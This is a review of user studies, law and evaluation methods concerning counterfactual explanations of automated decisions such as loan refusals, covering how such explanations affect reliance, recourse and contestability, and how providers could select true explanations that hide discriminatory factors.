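Explanations can also make people more inclined to follow advice. In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments on a fictional app that advises people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. Each experiment had 45 participants without diabetes, split into three groups. One group saw counterfactuals, for example that the app would have advised a normal dose if the temperature had been above 30 degrees. Another saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had proved correct. The third saw no explanation.

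In the first experiment, people who saw counterfactuals were better at identifying the factor behind the app's advice than people who saw no explanation, and they felt they understood the app better. But they were not reliably better at predicting its advice. Across all participants, how well people thought they understood the app was unrelated to how well they predicted its advice.

The second experiment came closer to testing scrutiny, because a third of the app's advice was wrong. Its mistakes came from faulty thresholds. For example, temperatures above 26 degrees called for a higher dose, but the app adjusted for heat only above 31. Participants first made 18 practice decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. Someone who worked out the true threshold from this feedback could have used a counterfactual about temperature to see where the app went wrong.

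Few people seem to have managed this. In the next 30 cases, both groups with explanations followed the advice more often than the group without, but they did not make reliably more correct decisions (p = .192). So the explanations mainly made people more compliant. This effect was clear for the past examples (p < .001) but fragile for counterfactuals, where it reached p = .049 only after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person who followed the advice just a third of the time. The two experiments had different participants, so they also can't show that feeling well informed led people to follow bad advice.

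### Software that is mostly wrong

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, report a change in the opposite direction. Seven therapists and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth. They rated each movement on their own, then saw the software's rating with an explanation and could revise theirs. Each participant made eight decisions with feature importance alone and eight with counterfactuals added. The software was wrong in five of the eight decisions in each set.

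Lee and Chew conclude that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%, but that figure is the overall rise in correct decisions (29 out of 136). It combines two changes, which we can separate using the paper's counts.

| Extra rejections with counterfactuals | Software wrong | Software right |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56 points) | 4 of 30 (13 points) |
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31 points) | 6 of 21 (29 points) |

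The therapists became more suspicious of right and wrong ratings by about the same amount. The laypeople rejected many more wrong ratings and only a few more right ones, so they seem to have become better at telling the two apart.

The lay result is striking, but ten students are weak evidence. Their 28 extra rejections amount to about three each, so a strong reaction from a few of them could account for much of the effect. The result also fits poorly with another of Lee and Chew's findings. When the software was wrong, seeing its rating lowered the students' F1 score (an accuracy measure, here out of 100) by 18 points with feature importance and by 14 points with counterfactuals, compared with their unaided ratings. If counterfactuals had raised the share of errors they caught by 56 points, we would expect a much larger gap between those two drops. The mismatch may arise because the videos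 in the counterfactual condition were easier, so the students were already doing better before they saw any explanation.

Testing people on software that is usually wrong also makes any explanation that raises their suspicion look more helpful than it is. If the software had been right 80% of the time and the students had reacted in the same way, then in 100 decisions they would have caught about 11 more errors but rejected about 11 more correct ratings, for no net gain.

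Participants trusted the software less with counterfactuals, rating their trust at 45 out of 100, compared with 74 without them. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the software's true accuracy of 37.5%. But participants also found the version with counterfactuals more frustrating, and may have rejected its ratings partly because the explanations confused them. The students also spent 17 seconds longer on each decision, so asking them to take more time might have helped as much.

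### Loan applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested more people on a task closer to lending. Their 288 participants, most of whom knew little about approving loans, decided eight applications after practising on eight others. One group had no AI. The others saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%, with either no explanation or one of four kinds. The AI was right in only five of the eight main cases.

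On average, participants followed the AI's three wrong predictions 77% of the time and its five correct ones 69% of the time. The AI's confidence probably misled them, because it was high for two of the three wrong predictions and low for three of the five correct ones.

Cau and Spano expected feature importance to improve accuracy the most, but its effect was not reliable. Counterfactuals came closer to a reliable effect (p = .0149) but missed the .01 threshold that Cau and Spano had set to allow for several tests. They then split the results by whether the AI was right and concluded that counterfactuals increased reliance on its correct predictions.

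Cau and Spano's figures suggest a slightly different conclusion, that people given counterfactuals followed fewer wrong predictions and about as many right ones. This would mean they got better at telling the two apart, rather than just becoming more suspicious of the AI. Counterfactuals apparently raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong, which would take a success rate of 20% to about 37%. When the AI was right, the gain was only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03. But Cau and Spano ran this analysis, along with several others, after seeing the main results. They also used the group without AI as the baseline, so the comparison doesn't show that counterfactuals are better than advice without an explanation.

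Cau and Spano measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys hard thinking, rather than the cognitive ability their paper's title suggests. Among people who saw explanations, those who enjoyed hard thinking more were no more accurate than those who enjoyed it less (p = .78). Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature importance, but they decided at least as accurately with counterfactuals.

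## Can people use a counterfactual to contest or change a decision?

Counterfactual explanations can help people change a decision, at least in simulated tasks, but they can lead people to make poor choices when the suggested change doesn't suit their circumstances. They are less useful for contesting a decision, because they show people how to satisfy a rule but not whether the rule is right.

A person who seeks recourse accepts the lender's rule and asks how to meet it, while a person who contests a refusal asks whether the lender had the right data, applied its rule correctly, and should have such a rule.

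### Sound advice, no grounds for complaint

In the earlier loan example, the applicant from district D scored 40 and needed 50. Suppose the applicant has paid off half of the £5,000 debt, but the lender's records are out of date. At four points per £1,000 of debt, the correct figure would raise the score to 50, so the applicant should already have the loan.

The lender's explanation, "With £5,000 more income, you would have got the loan", gives the applicant no reason to check the debt figure. If that figure is wrong, the applicant might spend a year trying to earn more when a phone call could have corrected the error.

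Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that advice about the easiest change can hide a factor like race and lead people to believe that the outcome was within their control. They contrast counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US law requires lenders to give for a refusal. One way to find these reasons, according to the official guidance, is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. The averages below are invented.

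| Factor | Refused applicant | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +70 | +64 | +6 |
| Debt | −20 | −12 | −8 |
| Living in D | −10 | −1 | −9 |
| Total | 40 | 51 | −11 |

This method gives the district and the debt as the principal reasons. It leaves out income because this applicant earns more than the average person who passed, yet income is the only factor in the counterfactual. Both explanations are accurate, but only the principal reasons give the applicant grounds for complaint.

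### What the advice takes for granted

Counterfactuals may look better suited to recourse, but Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that have to hold before the advice is useful.

One assumption is that a change to a feature corresponds to an action a person can take, but few real actions change only one feature. Suppose the lender also awards two points for each year in the current job, and an applicant with five years' service scores 40 in total. The explanation still recommends £5,000 more income, as if income could change by itself. If the applicant gets it by changing employer, they gain ten points for income but lose ten for length of service, so the lender refuses them again. If they stay for two more years and get a rise of only £3,000, they gain six points for income and four for service, and pass.

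Another assumption is that the smallest change can be identified from the data. As the loan example showed, which change is smallest depends on the scale chosen for each feature, and no scale taken from past data reflects how hard a change would be for a particular applicant. A parent who can't take on more shifts may find a small rise in income harder to achieve than a large cut in spending.

Advice about one decision can also conflict with a person's other goals. Barocas and colleagues imagine somebody who plans to change jobs for better health insurance, but whose lender recommends staying longer in the current job. Following that advice may help the person get the loan but leave them worse off overall.

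The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, that every step in the recommended direction improves the applicant's chances, and that the model gives only yes-or-no answers. Lenders often retrain their models, which is why Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender has to honour. A model might also give higher scores to people with two to four years in a job than to those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target would end up worse off. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who learns how to get an expensive loan may never find out that a different change would have qualified them for a cheap one.

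A lender could give better advice if it knew more about each applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade their privacy. The lender also chooses which advice to give. Barocas and colleagues point out that it could recommend changes leading to whichever interest rate is most profitable.

### When the system doesn't know about the rent

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested what happens when the person has a constraint that the system doesn't know about. Participants recruited online acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had a rating of up to five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star to a skill.

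The plan had to get the student accepted quickly, because the student was struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out. The model assessed applications using only the stars. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and 1 cent for one that took three.

Upadhyay and colleagues ran three experiments, with 100, 100 and 102 people in the analysis. Every participant saw both explanations being compared. A counterfactual showed a set of star ratings that would have got the student in. The main alternative was a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most to the decision, without any target. In some timetables, following the explanation led to a quick success. In others it took three semesters, although a two-semester plan existed.

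| Experiment | Explanation | Plans that succeeded | Average semesters when the advice didn't fit the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.90 |
| 1 | Ranked list | 77.2% | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bar chart of feature importance | 81.0% | 2.62 |
| 2 | Ranked list | 79.2% | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.95 |
| 3 | Ranked list | 72.3% | 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not reliably raise the success rate, even though it gave people a target guaranteed to work. When the timetable made that target slow to reach, most people pursued it anyway. Successful plans took two or three semesters. In these slow cases, those made with the counterfactual averaged 2.90, so only about one in ten took two semesters, compared with about half of those made with the ranked list. When the target fit the timetable, plans made with the counterfactual were slightly faster than those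 made with the list (2.00 semesters against 2.08).

Showing people two counterfactuals raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points. When one of them fitted the timetable, people also made faster plans than with the list (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither did, people still tended to follow one of them, and some wrote that they had no choice. This supports giving applicants several counterfactuals, provided that at least one suits them.

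About three quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the other explanation to the ranked list. Those who liked counterfactuals praised their exact numbers, but those numbers also led people into slow plans.

The researchers designed the timetables to clash with the advice, so the experiments show that counterfactuals can mislead people in this way, but not how often they do. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that real applicants have even more circumstances that a system can't see. That is plausible, but the ranked list had an advantage it might lack elsewhere. An extra star in any skill always helped, so people could safely substitute one skill for another. The list also ranked skills by their weight in the model, which is more useful for planning than a list of the factors on which an applicant did worst, like the one in the lending example.

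### Understanding one's own refusal

Recourse also depends on whether people can tell when they have changed enough to get a different decision. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test of this with 252 American participants, who imagined that a lender had refused them a loan. Half saw point counterfactuals. The others saw a range for each feature, and any application within all the ranges was certain to succeed. In each half, some people saw numbers in a table, others saw sentences and others diagrams.

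Participants answered 12 questions, each with an explanation of a particular refusal. They had to pick the change most likely to win approval, predict the outcome of an altered application, and say which feature of an approved application could change least before the application would be refused. People shown ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for people shown points, which is probably not far above guessing.

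Part of this gain arises because people given ranges could read the answer directly from the explanation. A range shows where approval stops being certain, which people need to know for two of the three kinds of question. A point doesn't show that limit, so 45 of the 125 people given points said they had judged an application by how close it came to the suggested values. This method can fail because an application close to those values may still be rejected.

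Still, a refused applicant who wants to know whether they now qualify needs this information. The result is also compatible with Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment, in which ranges did not help people predict an AI's valuations. Those participants had to apply what they had learned to new houses, while VanNostrand and colleagues' participants had an explanation for the specific application they were looking at. Ranges may therefore help people act on their own case without teaching them how the system works in general.

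How the lender presented the information made no reliable difference to how well people understood it, although people shown diagrams finished about two minutes sooner than people shown sentences.

People could follow the explanations and still object to them. In written comments, 69 of the 252 people were confused about why the lender had chosen those values, especially when the advice seemed backwards, such as asking to borrow more. One found the reason for the refusal clear, "but WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". A few suspected the lender of being predatory. These people wanted the lender to justify its rule, but a counterfactual can only show how to satisfy it.

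### What people would contest

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 58 people what they would challenge about a refused home loan. Nearly half (28) named the factors behind the decision or the weight the lender gave them, and ten named the use of AI itself. Participants also chose the two explanations, out of five, that would best help someone contest the refusal. Counterfactuals received 17% of the choices, a list of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant received 21%, and a combination of the two received 29%. The lower share for counterfactuals alone fits what people wanted to challenge, because counterfactuals don't show the weights.

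In the main experiment, 267 participants each read one of 24 versions of a scenario about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan. The loan was for either a house or a holiday, and participants saw either the combined explanation or none. The bank's process was either fully automated or sent uncertain cases to an employee. Kim either had no right of appeal, could object and submit more information, or could ask a new human reviewer to decide afresh.

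The explanation made people rate the information Kim received as much fairer. A right of appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect on that rating. Overall fairness was more closely linked to ratings of the procedure than to ratings of the information.

Yurrita and colleagues expected explanations and appeals to reinforce each other, since people need arguments to appeal. They found no sign of this. The right of appeal improved ratings about as much whether or not Kim had an explanation to base an appeal on. So people may think a process is fair because it includes an appeal, even if the applicant has little chance of using it well.

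Participants did not rate the appeals highly, either. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's opportunity to express a view at −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 with the chance to object and −0.65 with a new reviewer. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero.

Nobody in this experiment wrote an appeal, so it can't show whether explanations improve appeals. It also can't isolate the effect of counterfactuals, because everyone who saw a counterfactual also saw the list of weights.

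### A letter from the housing department

In a later study, *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to visitors. Amsterdam had planned a system to score reports of illegal holiday rentals, so that officials could decide which to investigate, but had not put it into use. In the 2023 interviews, each person read a mock letter from their own city that accused them of letting their home illegally and warned of a possible fine of up to €21,750.

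They then saw an information sheet about the system, with a feature-importance explanation of their score. The street counted most towards suspicion (+3.87), followed by whether the report was anonymous (+2.5). More than anything, all 21 wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and this explanation didn't satisfy them. They wanted the city to identify the rule they had broken and the evidence for it. One complained that a probability could rest on "a thousand things" and asked for concrete reasoning instead of numbers.

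How people would respond depended on whether they thought the city was right. They would accept a well-supported warning if they had broken the rules, and could produce their licence if they had one. Some started to question the system, but only when they imagined that they had never let the home, because it is hard to prove that something didn't happen.

The interviews included no counterfactuals, but one could disappoint in the same way. An owner told "If you had lived on another street, the system would not have flagged you" still wouldn't know what they did wrong or how to prove their innocence. The counterfactual might support a complaint that the city treats some streets unfairly, much like the complaint about district D. But it was mainly people with experience of fairness in AI who wanted to challenge the weights, and only two of the 21 interviewees worked in that area. People who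 knew little about AI mostly didn't see how information about its workings would help them.

Participants asked for several things that no explanation can supply. They generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. Some thought people could only feasibly challenge the system itself as a group, because they could then compare cases and find repeated errors. Comparing cases would also provide better evidence of bias than a single explanation does. Many participants resented having to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time they had lost because of an error.

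These interviews come closer to real use than the loan experiments, because the participants owned homes that such a system could flag. But the accusation was fictional, and the sample was small and unusually knowledgeable, with a third of participants highly familiar with AI. None of the four studies described so far followed real applicants through a new application or an appeal, so they can't show whether explanations help people succeed at either one.

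### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets organisations make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only in certain circumstances. If they rely on a contract or the person's consent, they must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

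A lender can't necessarily avoid these duties by buying its scores from another company. The EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily (case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*).

The same court ruled on what people must be told about such a score in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the ruling, which entitles people to an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied". They must also be able to understand which of their personal data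 the company used.

The Court also said, without using the word "counterfactual", that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. It did not require this, but it said that handing over the algorithm alone was not enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

The ruling therefore supports counterfactuals as part of an explanation, but "with £5,000 more income" would probably not be enough alone, because it doesn't tell the applicant that the lender also used their debt and district. An applicant who knew the lender had used their debt could ask to see the figure and, if it was out of date, contest the refusal on that ground.

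Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that organisations base on certain high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. The right can apply even when a human made the final decision, a situation Article 22 often doesn't cover. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's other rules on high-risk systems.

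US credit law is older and more specific about reasons, but it doesn't require counterfactuals. As Barocas and colleagues describe the rules, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice with the specific reasons, in practice no more than four, and may not leave out any principal reason. But the lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short.

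Such a notice can be worse than a counterfactual for recourse, because it may give no target and sometimes not even a direction. But it can be better for contesting a decision. If the lender in the example followed these rules and used the averages in the table, it would have to mention the district in its notice, even if the applicant could easily earn another £5,000.

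## How can a true counterfactual mislead?

Every counterfactual in the loan example is true, but an applicant could still form a false belief from reading one. They might mistake a fact about the lender's model for a fact about who repays loans, or assume that a feature mattered most because the explanation named it. The lender might also have picked the one counterfactual that does not reveal its district rule.

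### Facts about the model and facts about the world

Most models learn correlations. People who rent penthouses tend to be well paid, so a model may use penthouses to predict salaries. It can then be true that the model would have predicted a higher salary for Tom if he had rented a penthouse, although renting one won't get him a pay rise.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people distinguish between these two things. In their first experiment, 93 people in the UK and Ireland considered how a friend, Tom, could increase his salary, looking at nine factors from an advanced degree to an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The rest also read a counterfactual for each factor,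 for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone then gave two ratings from 0 to 100 for each factor. For the office plant, they rated whether they would expect employees with one to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of raising his salary.

Counterfactuals raised the recommendations (p < .001 against either of the other groups), but did not reliably change the expectations of people who already knew the prediction (p = .36). So people became more willing to recommend an office plant without becoming more convinced that plants are associated with high salaries. The effect on recommendations was small, as group differences accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. It was not reliable for an advanced degree or the choice between public and private sector, which people already thought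 affected pay.

Tešić and Hahn invented the factors and the counterfactuals, and some participants may have taken these odd statements as hints about the answers the experimenters wanted. The experiment also measured advice to an imaginary friend, which had no consequences for the participants.

A second experiment, with 271 people, tested a warning. About half of each group read a note about correlation and causation. For people who saw counterfactuals, the note said the explanations described correlations the AI had found, not what caused higher salaries. The note had its own page and appeared again before the questions, so it was more prominent than small print in a letter would be.

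The warning lowered the recommendations of people who saw counterfactuals (p = .01) to about the level of those who saw only the prediction. But this time the prediction alone had also raised recommendations. People who read both the counterfactuals and the warning still gave higher ratings than people who read a similar warning but heard nothing about an AI (p = .002). So the warning seems to have removed the effect of the counterfactuals, but not the effect of hearing that an AI used these factors.

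This confusion is less of a problem for recourse when the model itself makes the decision, because a higher income would get the applicant the loan whether or not it made them more likely to repay. It could be a bigger problem for scrutiny. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". An applicant who learns that living outside D would have got them the loan might conclude that living in D makes people less likely to repay, and so accept the penalty as reasonable. Tešić and Hahn didn't ask about fairness, so this remains a conjecture.

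### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also draw conclusions about the model that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom said they knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw models that rated people's risk of chronic disease as high or low. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different patient and disease:

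- a counterfactual, for example that the model would have predicted a low risk if the patient's glucose had been 150 and their body mass index (BMI) 30
- a feature-importance chart, which showed how much the model relied on each feature overall
- a decision-surface plot, which mapped the model's prediction for different values of two features while the others stayed the same
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

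For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one was true or false. The other sounded relevant but went beyond the explanation, so the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, the counterfactual about glucose and BMI doesn't show whether those were the most important features for that patient.

| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Recognised what it left open |
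|---|---|---|
| Decision-surface plot | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39% directly, and the other figures in the last column follow from their regression coefficients. People over-read feature importance most often, taking a chart about the whole model to show whether a feature had raised or lowered one patient's risk. Feature-importance scores for a single decision can show this, so people might not over-read them in the same way.

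Of the four explanations Xuan and colleagues tested, people over-read counterfactuals least often, but most still failed to recognise what the counterfactual left open. Even this modest advantage may be partly due to confusion. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than the charts and plots, and someone confused by an explanation has good reason to answer "cannot infer". That answer was always right for statements the explanation left open and always wrong for statements it settled, so confusion could explain how counterfactuals scored on both. Xuan and colleagues found that unconfident people chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than others, but they pooled all four explanations in that check.

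In the loan example, "with £5,000 more income" could easily suggest that low income was the main reason for the refusal, yet this applicant earned more than the average person who narrowly passed. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns of a related error, in which people apply a counterfactual about one case to unrelated cases and become overconfident.

It is hard to warn people about everything an explanation leaves out. Xuan and colleagues suggest adding a second explanation, such as feature importance alongside a counterfactual, so that readers needn't guess which features mattered. They didn't test this, and it may be risky, since feature importance led to the most false inferences in their study. Feature importance scores for the individual decision would be more suitable than a chart of the whole model, because readers were trying to work out what had mattered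 for one person.

### Choosing which truth to tell

In the loan example, the lender can give the applicant a true explanation that cites income, debt or the district. If it cites only income, the explanation is still true, but the lender has kept the district rule hidden.

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much choice a provider has between counterfactuals. They ran ten methods of finding counterfactuals on 40 datasets, using two kinds of model and 200 cases from each dataset. In one example, a model predicted that a 26-year-old Native American or Alaskan woman earned less than $50,000 a year. Of the nine methods that found a counterfactual, six changed her sex or race and three changed neither. Anyone who wanted to hide a model's use of race could pick one of those three.

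For each case, they also calculated the share of features that at least one counterfactual left out. The average was 99.6% for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. A provider who can choose among the ten methods can therefore almost always avoid mentioning a particular feature.

That figure overstates the scope for deception because it includes features that had no effect on the decision, and leaving those out hides nothing. A feature can also appear in a counterfactual without being needed to change the decision. Two of the methods changed the woman's race along with her age, capital gains and other facts. Two others made the same increase in capital gains, from nothing to $8,614, and that was enough by itself. The two longer counterfactuals are therefore no evidence that race mattered. A better measure would count only features that could have changed the decision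 alone, as the district could for the loan applicant.

A provider can choose which counterfactual to show even if it uses only one method. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) point out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that the provider can adjust the method's settings or, if the method involves chance, rerun it until it produces a convenient answer. They suggest that providers might do this to avoid liability for a discriminatory model, promote their own beliefs, or make money.

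Greene and colleagues explore the commercial motive by proposing a platform where advertisers bid to appear beside explanations. A training company might pay to appear beside an explanation that recommends learning Python, which would give the platform a reason to favour that explanation over others. A provider could also add unnecessary changes to an explanation to attract more advertisers, which Greene and colleagues call a "spam explanation". Such an explanation could still be true, in that making all the changes together would reverse the decision.

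A counterfactual can also hide discrimination by listing unnecessary changes. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank telling a woman that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, when changing her gender alone would have been enough.

These papers show that providers have the opportunity and a motive to mislead people, but they don't show how often this happens. Providers may also leave out an important reason without meaning to. Brughmans and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners who got conflicting explanations from different methods used the method they knew best.

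### When an explanation leaves out race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether selective explanations could lead people to trust a biased model. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to help judges decide on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored the other two.

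Next, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three summaries of its behaviour. They said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender included? | Jail and court record included? | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Summary | No | No | 70% |
| Summary | No | Yes | 88% |

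All three summaries matched the model's predictions for at least 97% of defendants. Two could do this without using race or gender because other facts about a defendant correlate with both. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too large to dismiss.

Lakkaraju and Bastani warned every student that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most still trusted the model when the summary left out race and gender. Because they all received the warning, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

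The summaries were sets of if-then rules for the whole model, not counterfactuals. When a summary of a whole model leaves out race, it suggests that the model doesn't use race. A counterfactual about one person's income doesn't suggest this, so it may mislead fewer people. In Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment, counterfactuals that left out gender did not reliably raise trust in a biased assistant.

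The way the students judged the model carries over to counterfactuals. They went by the features they could see, and when the explanation didn't mention race, many assumed that the model didn't use it. At least one participant in Dodge and colleagues' study seems to have made a similar inference from a counterfactual.

### Would more counterfactuals help?

A lender has less control over what an applicant learns if it has to provide several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues favoured giving people a varied set, and Goethals and colleagues agree that this can benefit loan applicants. But a lender that chooses the whole set could still limit what the applicant learns by sending three counterfactuals that all concern income and debt.

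Letting people ask their own questions would take that choice away from the lender. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried this with the six students who had not taken part in the main experiment. These students could explore different explanations of the biased model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it, which is close to the share among students who saw its actual rules. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to establish much, and they had a good idea of what to look for because they had already taken part in a survey about which features a bail model should leave out.

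A refused applicant would have to suspect the district before asking about it, or else work through the possible questions. The income model in Brughmans and colleagues' example had 14 features, which allows 14 questions about changing one feature and 91 about changing two, before considering how much to change each. In the Karlsruhe experiment, students who controlled the search for counterfactuals found the work more frustrating than those without controls and learned no more. An applicant with a grievance might be more persistent than those students, but would probably have less technical knowledge.

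A regulator could require every refusal letter to state whether living in a different district would by itself have changed the decision. Applicants would have only one more sentence to read, and the lender couldn't leave it out. But, as with race in Dodge and colleagues' data, the answer could be "no" even when the district had counted against the applicant. Judging by how people over-read explanations in Xuan and colleagues' study, many applicants would take that "no" to mean that the district had played no part.

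## Do ratings and simplified tests predict performance on the actual task?

A true explanation can mislead its readers, so researchers can't judge one just by checking it against the model. Watching people use an explanation for its real purpose is slow and expensive, so most researchers rely on a formula, a rating or a simplified test. These substitutes often give conflicting results. In one pair of experiments, people trusted one kind of explanation more when predicting an AI's answers and another kind more when making their own decisions. In the decision task, they caught more of the AI's errors with the kind they trusted less.

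### From formulas to ratings

Liedeker and colleagues compared their seven formulas with ratings from their 167 participants. They used 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, on poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

Across all 85, only one formula correlated reliably with the average rating (r = 0.307), accounting for about 9% of the variation in ratings. It measures how much closer the altered case is to real cases in its new class than to those in any other class. The other six formulas, including those for closeness and sparsity, had correlations weaker than 0.1.

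The correlations also differed between datasets. A score for how unrelated the changed features are correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms, but positively for obesity. For heart disease, no formula correlated reliably with any rating. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, low ratings meant approval, and they don't mention reversing the scale, so people may have preferred the opposite. Either way, the correlations are equally weak or inconsistent.

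Combining the formulas did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average every kind predicted ratings worse than always guessing the mean rating. One combination accounted for 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, but it was the best of 127 tried on only 25 explanations, so luck probably played a large part.

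Formulas may be somewhat better than these results suggest. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Individual participants also agreed little with each other, so the average rating would change with a different set of raters, and no formula can closely predict an average like that. The method that produced the counterfactuals already favoured close and realistic changes, so a formula might still be able to tell a reasonable counterfactual from a terrible one.

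### Which change would people rather make?

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked whether people choose the closest counterfactual. In a pilot study, 20 crowd workers considered 20 refused loan applications, each with two alternative changes that would have secured the loan. The workers chose the closer one 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

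This figure doesn't measure how well closeness predicts choices in general, because the researchers picked pairs in which closeness conflicted with their view of which changes were hard. Participants therefore disagreed with that view nearly two-thirds of the time. One participant, for example, would rather move from the private sector to a government job than borrow less.

The main study, with 41 people, estimated how hard each person found each kind of change. In a first interview, participants chose between 25 pairs of changes. The researchers used these choices to calculate a personal distance:

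$$\sum_i w_i \, \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the difficulty of changing feature $i$ for that person, and $\text{range}_i$ puts the features on a common scale. In the loan example, with both features divided by 10, the debt change had a distance of 0.25 and the income change 0.5. If an applicant finds cutting debt by a pound three times as hard as earning an extra pound, the debt change's distance rises to 0.75, so the income change is closer.

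In a second interview, participants chose the change with the smaller personal distance over the one with the smaller ordinary distance 80% of the time. They also had limits on how much they could change. One said they couldn't realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs.

Choudhury and colleagues then built a model that discards changes beyond a person's limits and picks the remaining change with the smallest personal distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%), but they had derived it from the same interviews, so it needs testing on new people.

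Closeness therefore seems to predict preferences fairly well when it reflects the person's own circumstances, which could improve advice about recourse. But the participants were imagining being refused, and many came from student mailing lists or the researchers' contacts. The study also measured which advice people preferred to follow, not whether they could spot an unjustified refusal.

### Ratings that predict other ratings

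In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven specific qualities, and the analysis used ratings from 196 of them. Together, the seven qualities accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction.

Feasibility and "trust" (believing that the suggested change would bring about the desired result) best predicted satisfaction. An extra point on either six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction, with the other ratings held constant. The other five qualities alone still accounted for 58% of the variation in satisfaction. Fairness added almost nothing to the prediction once the other ratings were included.

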